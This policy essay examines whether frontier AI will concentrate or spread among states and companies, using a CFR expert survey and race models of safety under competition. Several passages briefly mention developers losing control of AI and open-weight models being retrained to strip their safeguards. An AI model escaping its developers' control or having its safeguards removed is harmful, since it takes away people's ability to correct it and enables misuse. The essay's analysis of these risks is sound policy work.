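Russia and China call for more centres of power, but AI could spread to dozens of states and companies, many more than either government proposes. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey in which 362 experts estimated how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 54% expected it to spread and 46% expected it to stay concentrated. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale.

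One end of the survey's scale stood for two or three actors able to build frontier systems, and the other for dozens able to do so independently. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think the split in responses probably reflects two views of the technology. If progress keeps requiring more data and computing power, few actors will be able to afford to build frontier models. If better algorithms or chips make those models small and cheap, many will.

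More than 65% of the experts thought that a major open-source release, or a group of developing countries pooling their compute, would spread capability. More than 60% thought that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a leading laboratory would concentrate it, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would too. About 43% expected even a binding treaty to concentrate capability, perhaps because they were thinking of Cold War limits on nuclear weapons.

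The majority for diffusion came from the oldest experts. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. Of the experts who gave a location, 84% worked in North America, so the results are a poor guide to opinion in China or India.

More than 80% of the experts also expected countries to have weak common rules for AI or none, so at least a third must have expected both many developers and weak or no rules. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, calls this future "Fragmented Multipolarity", though many of the new developers would be companies, which cannot be poles.

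### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the standard model of how the number of developers affects safety. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

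A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is 1, the most skilled team can lead the least skilled by at most the amount a team gains by dropping every precaution. When μ is 5, it can lead by up to five times that amount.

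In the simplest case, no team knows even its own capability, so all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

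The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | How much skill matters | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | μ = 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | μ = 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | μ = 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | μ = 5 | 3% | 1% |
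| Everyone's capability | μ = 5 | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When every team's capability is public, the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead over the runner-up allows, and the runner-up is likely to be closer with five teams than with two. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

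These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, all teams feel the same enmity and fear disaster equally, so the most capable team wins whenever teams know their own capabilities. Rendall and colleagues warn that whoever is prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. This could happen if one government feared disaster much less than the others. The model also ends when the first team succeeds, so it fits a race for a decisive lead better than a world in which a dozen developers reach the same level within a year.

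### What later models change

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly decides the race. They also found that when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger. This version of the race is closer to a world in which many developers have powerful AI.

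Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divided a fixed pool of resources among different numbers of firms. With more firms, more of the pool went to speed and less to safety. Once there were more than a certain number of firms, they kept racing even though they expected AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

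Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. With three laboratories, the risk of catastrophe is 75%, an input Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With two it falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. The fifth makes no difference because four laboratories already put as much of their compute into research as the model allows. A common rule that made all three laboratories slow down would cut the risk to 6%. In this model, agreeing on a rule reduces the risk much more than removing a competitor does, though a rule is presumably harder to agree on among more laboratories.

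Racing is not inevitable. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leader may stop at a chosen level of danger and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that two states can each have a selfish reason to pause if they think losing control would be bad enough. But if one state is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. With ten states instead of two, it is more likely that at least one would race. Roussel and colleagues use two players because computing power and talent are concentrated, but diffusion would end that concentration.

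Simulations have not settled how additional developers affect the risk. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a racing game with two to five players. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. The player in front at the end won a prize but could lose everything, and that risk rose with the number of times it had chosen unsafe development. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across language models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the game, and Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game cannot show how players would treat a shared danger. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) compares a multipolar version of a conflict game with a baseline, but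 does not claim that language models behave like states.

### Many small risks

If frontier AI spreads, several developers could each cause a disaster. Suppose each of *n* actors has the same probability *p* of causing one over some period, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75% with two actors and about 40% with ten. Ten actors would be as safe as two only if each of the ten cut its risk to about 1%.

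Real failures would often be related. If all ten actors used copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one disaster would be only 5%, but if one happened, all ten systems would fail at once. Competition raises the chance of disaster. If racing against nine others raised each actor's risk from 5% to 8%, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 57%. But a small accident might make everyone more careful, and actors with good AI could protect themselves against other actors' AI.

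The actors would not be equally dangerous either. Adding one reckless actor with a 20% risk to the original ten would raise the total from 40% to 52%, a larger increase than adding four ordinary actors would cause.

### What open-weight release spreads

An open-weight release mainly adds users, since a government that downloads a model may be unable to build the next one. The release still narrows the gap between states, because the best open models are only months behind the closed ones.

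Small groups may gain more than states do from the release of an open-weight model. A state needs large data centres to use a model throughout its economy or army, so a state with little compute will still be behind. A group planning a single attack may need only a few copies. The developer of a closed model can watch for dangerous requests and cut off customers who make them, but people who download an open-weight model can run it in private and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

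James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AI, thinks small groups will be a greater danger than war between great powers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would make biological and chemical weapons easier for terrorists to use and laboratory accidents more likely. It might also help small groups spread propaganda that destroys the trust a society needs to deal with such threats. Retaliation is a weak threat against a group that has no territory or can't be identified. Fearon thinks the United States and China have a common interest in keeping these abilities from spreading, but he expects AI's many peaceful uses to make this extremely difficult.

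The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise finds that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences. How much danger a release adds depends on how quickly defenders can use the same model. They can sometimes repair software within days, but making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

Gan makes a stronger case for openness. If every laboratory published its research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in Gan's model, catastrophe happens when a developer loses control of AI, and the model leaves out terrorists and foreign rivals. Laboratories also tend to publish late and keep some of their research private, which would bring back part of the race.

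### Companies as actors

In CFR's survey, 75% of the experts expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% thought AI companies would gain the most. Segal notes that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do. They could set technical standards before governments act, or cut a weak state off from models and compute in a dispute over taxes.

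Strong states are much harder to defy. A company's data centres are on some government's territory and need its electricity, courts and police. The US government can restrict a company's exports or cancel its contracts, and it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion" to move technology such as AI quickly from companies to its army. Yet governments do not always use these powers. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary promise of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed.

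A company is not a pole, but it can be a competitor in a race, and the race models use the number of competitors. The United States is one pole with several leading developers. If its government merged or nationalised them, there would be fewer competitors but the same number of great powers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. This support would also make the remaining companies more powerful.

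### The case for dispersion

The best argument for many capable actors is that none could dominate the others. Fearon observes that if AI could give its owner godlike powers, no safeguard would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. If several states and companies had similar systems, they could expose an attempt to seize power, defend themselves against it or help its victims.

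The political scientist T. V. Paul, Wivel and two other scholars think diffusion will help the United States and China avoid a major war (*Understanding change in times of crises*, 2026). They expect the rivalry to resemble a tug-of-war more than a fight to the death, because nuclear weapons discourage a direct attack, advanced technology spreads quickly, and many smaller states refuse to join either side's military alliance and demand concessions for their support. Deutsch and Singer also expected uncommitted states to mediate. As well as hosting talks, a middle power with skilled AI researchers could investigate a charge of sabotage, or inspect a data centre that one rival would not open to the other.

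He and colleagues acknowledge that a breakthrough, such as an attack that no defence could stop, could change this if one great power kept it to itself. They think that is unlikely in the near term because advances spread quickly. Segal is less sure, because self-improving AI could leave middle powers permanently behind.

The peace that He and colleagues expect is also limited. They still foresee proxy wars and more work for private military companies such as Russia's Wagner Group. Their argument is about war between great powers, so it offers little reassurance about accidents or terrorism.

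Governments and companies could spread the benefits of AI without giving everyone a private copy of the best models. A developer could offer other countries a powerful model over the internet and block requests for help with biological weapons. But those countries would then depend on the developer and its government.
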